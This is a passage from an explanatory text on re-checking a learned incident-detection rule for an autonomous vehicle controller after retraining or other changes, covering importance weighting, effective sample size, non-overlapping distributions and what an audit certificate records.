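The officer didn't have to label any new drives, but the estimate is rough. Treating the weights as exact and assuming that the rule catches every faster incident, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 33%. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 50 in this example, half the actual number.

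The loss grows quickly as the two controllers diverge. According to *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), the error of reweighted methods with $n$ labels is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2B^2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $B$ is now the largest weight. Doubling the largest weight therefore quadruples the number of labels needed for the same precision. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) relates the effective sample size to the Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and shows that it shrinks exponentially as the divergence grows. When the distributions are too far apart, the divergence is infinite and the usual error bound no longer holds, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out.

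Reweighting fails completely where the distributions don't overlap. If no labelled incident peaked between 3.2 and 3.39, there is none to weight more heavily, so the estimated miss rate stays at zero even if the new controller peaks in that range on every drive. The auditor can detect the gap from the speed logs but needs new labels to fill it.

Weighting whole recordings step by step is also risky. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* multiplies one factor per time step to get a run's weight. If every factor is 1.01, a run of 1,000 steps has a weight of about 21,000. The paper's method therefore stops reusing old runs once the old and new controllers differ by more than a preset amount. Weighting by peak speed alone avoids this problem, but it works only if nothing else affects the officer's verdict.

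### What to check after a change

After any material change, such as retraining, new brakes, heavier loads or a different route, the officer should label some new drives. The officer can start with a random sample of drives that the rule accepts. If none of 59 sampled drives is an incident, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted drives are incidents. Labelling them takes about two hours at two minutes per replay. In the opening example, the first drive would expose the problem nine times out of ten. This check doesn't measure the miss rate, which requires incidents from the new controller.

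The auditor can also look for drives unlike any that the officer has labelled. Chirra and colleagues select runs this way during training. Their method used about 1,950 requests on average and worked better than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000. A sudden rise in unfamiliar drives in the yard would be a good reason to suspend the certificate until the officer has labelled some of them.

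Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that using an old system's record as evidence for its replacement's reliability has a long history for mechanical systems but is harder to justify for software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a Bayesian version of this argument for a new system or environment, which needs evidence that failures are no more likely than before. For a learned specification, that evidence has to concern the specification's mistakes, because a retrained controller could have fewer incidents overall while the specification misses a larger share of them.

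The certificate should therefore record the test conditions: the controller version, the vehicle's brakes and load, the yard's layout, and the instructions given to the officer. It should also list the peak speed of every drive in the pool the auditor sampled from, including the unlabelled drives. Without these speeds, a later auditor can't calculate the weights or tell whether the new drives overlap with the old ones.
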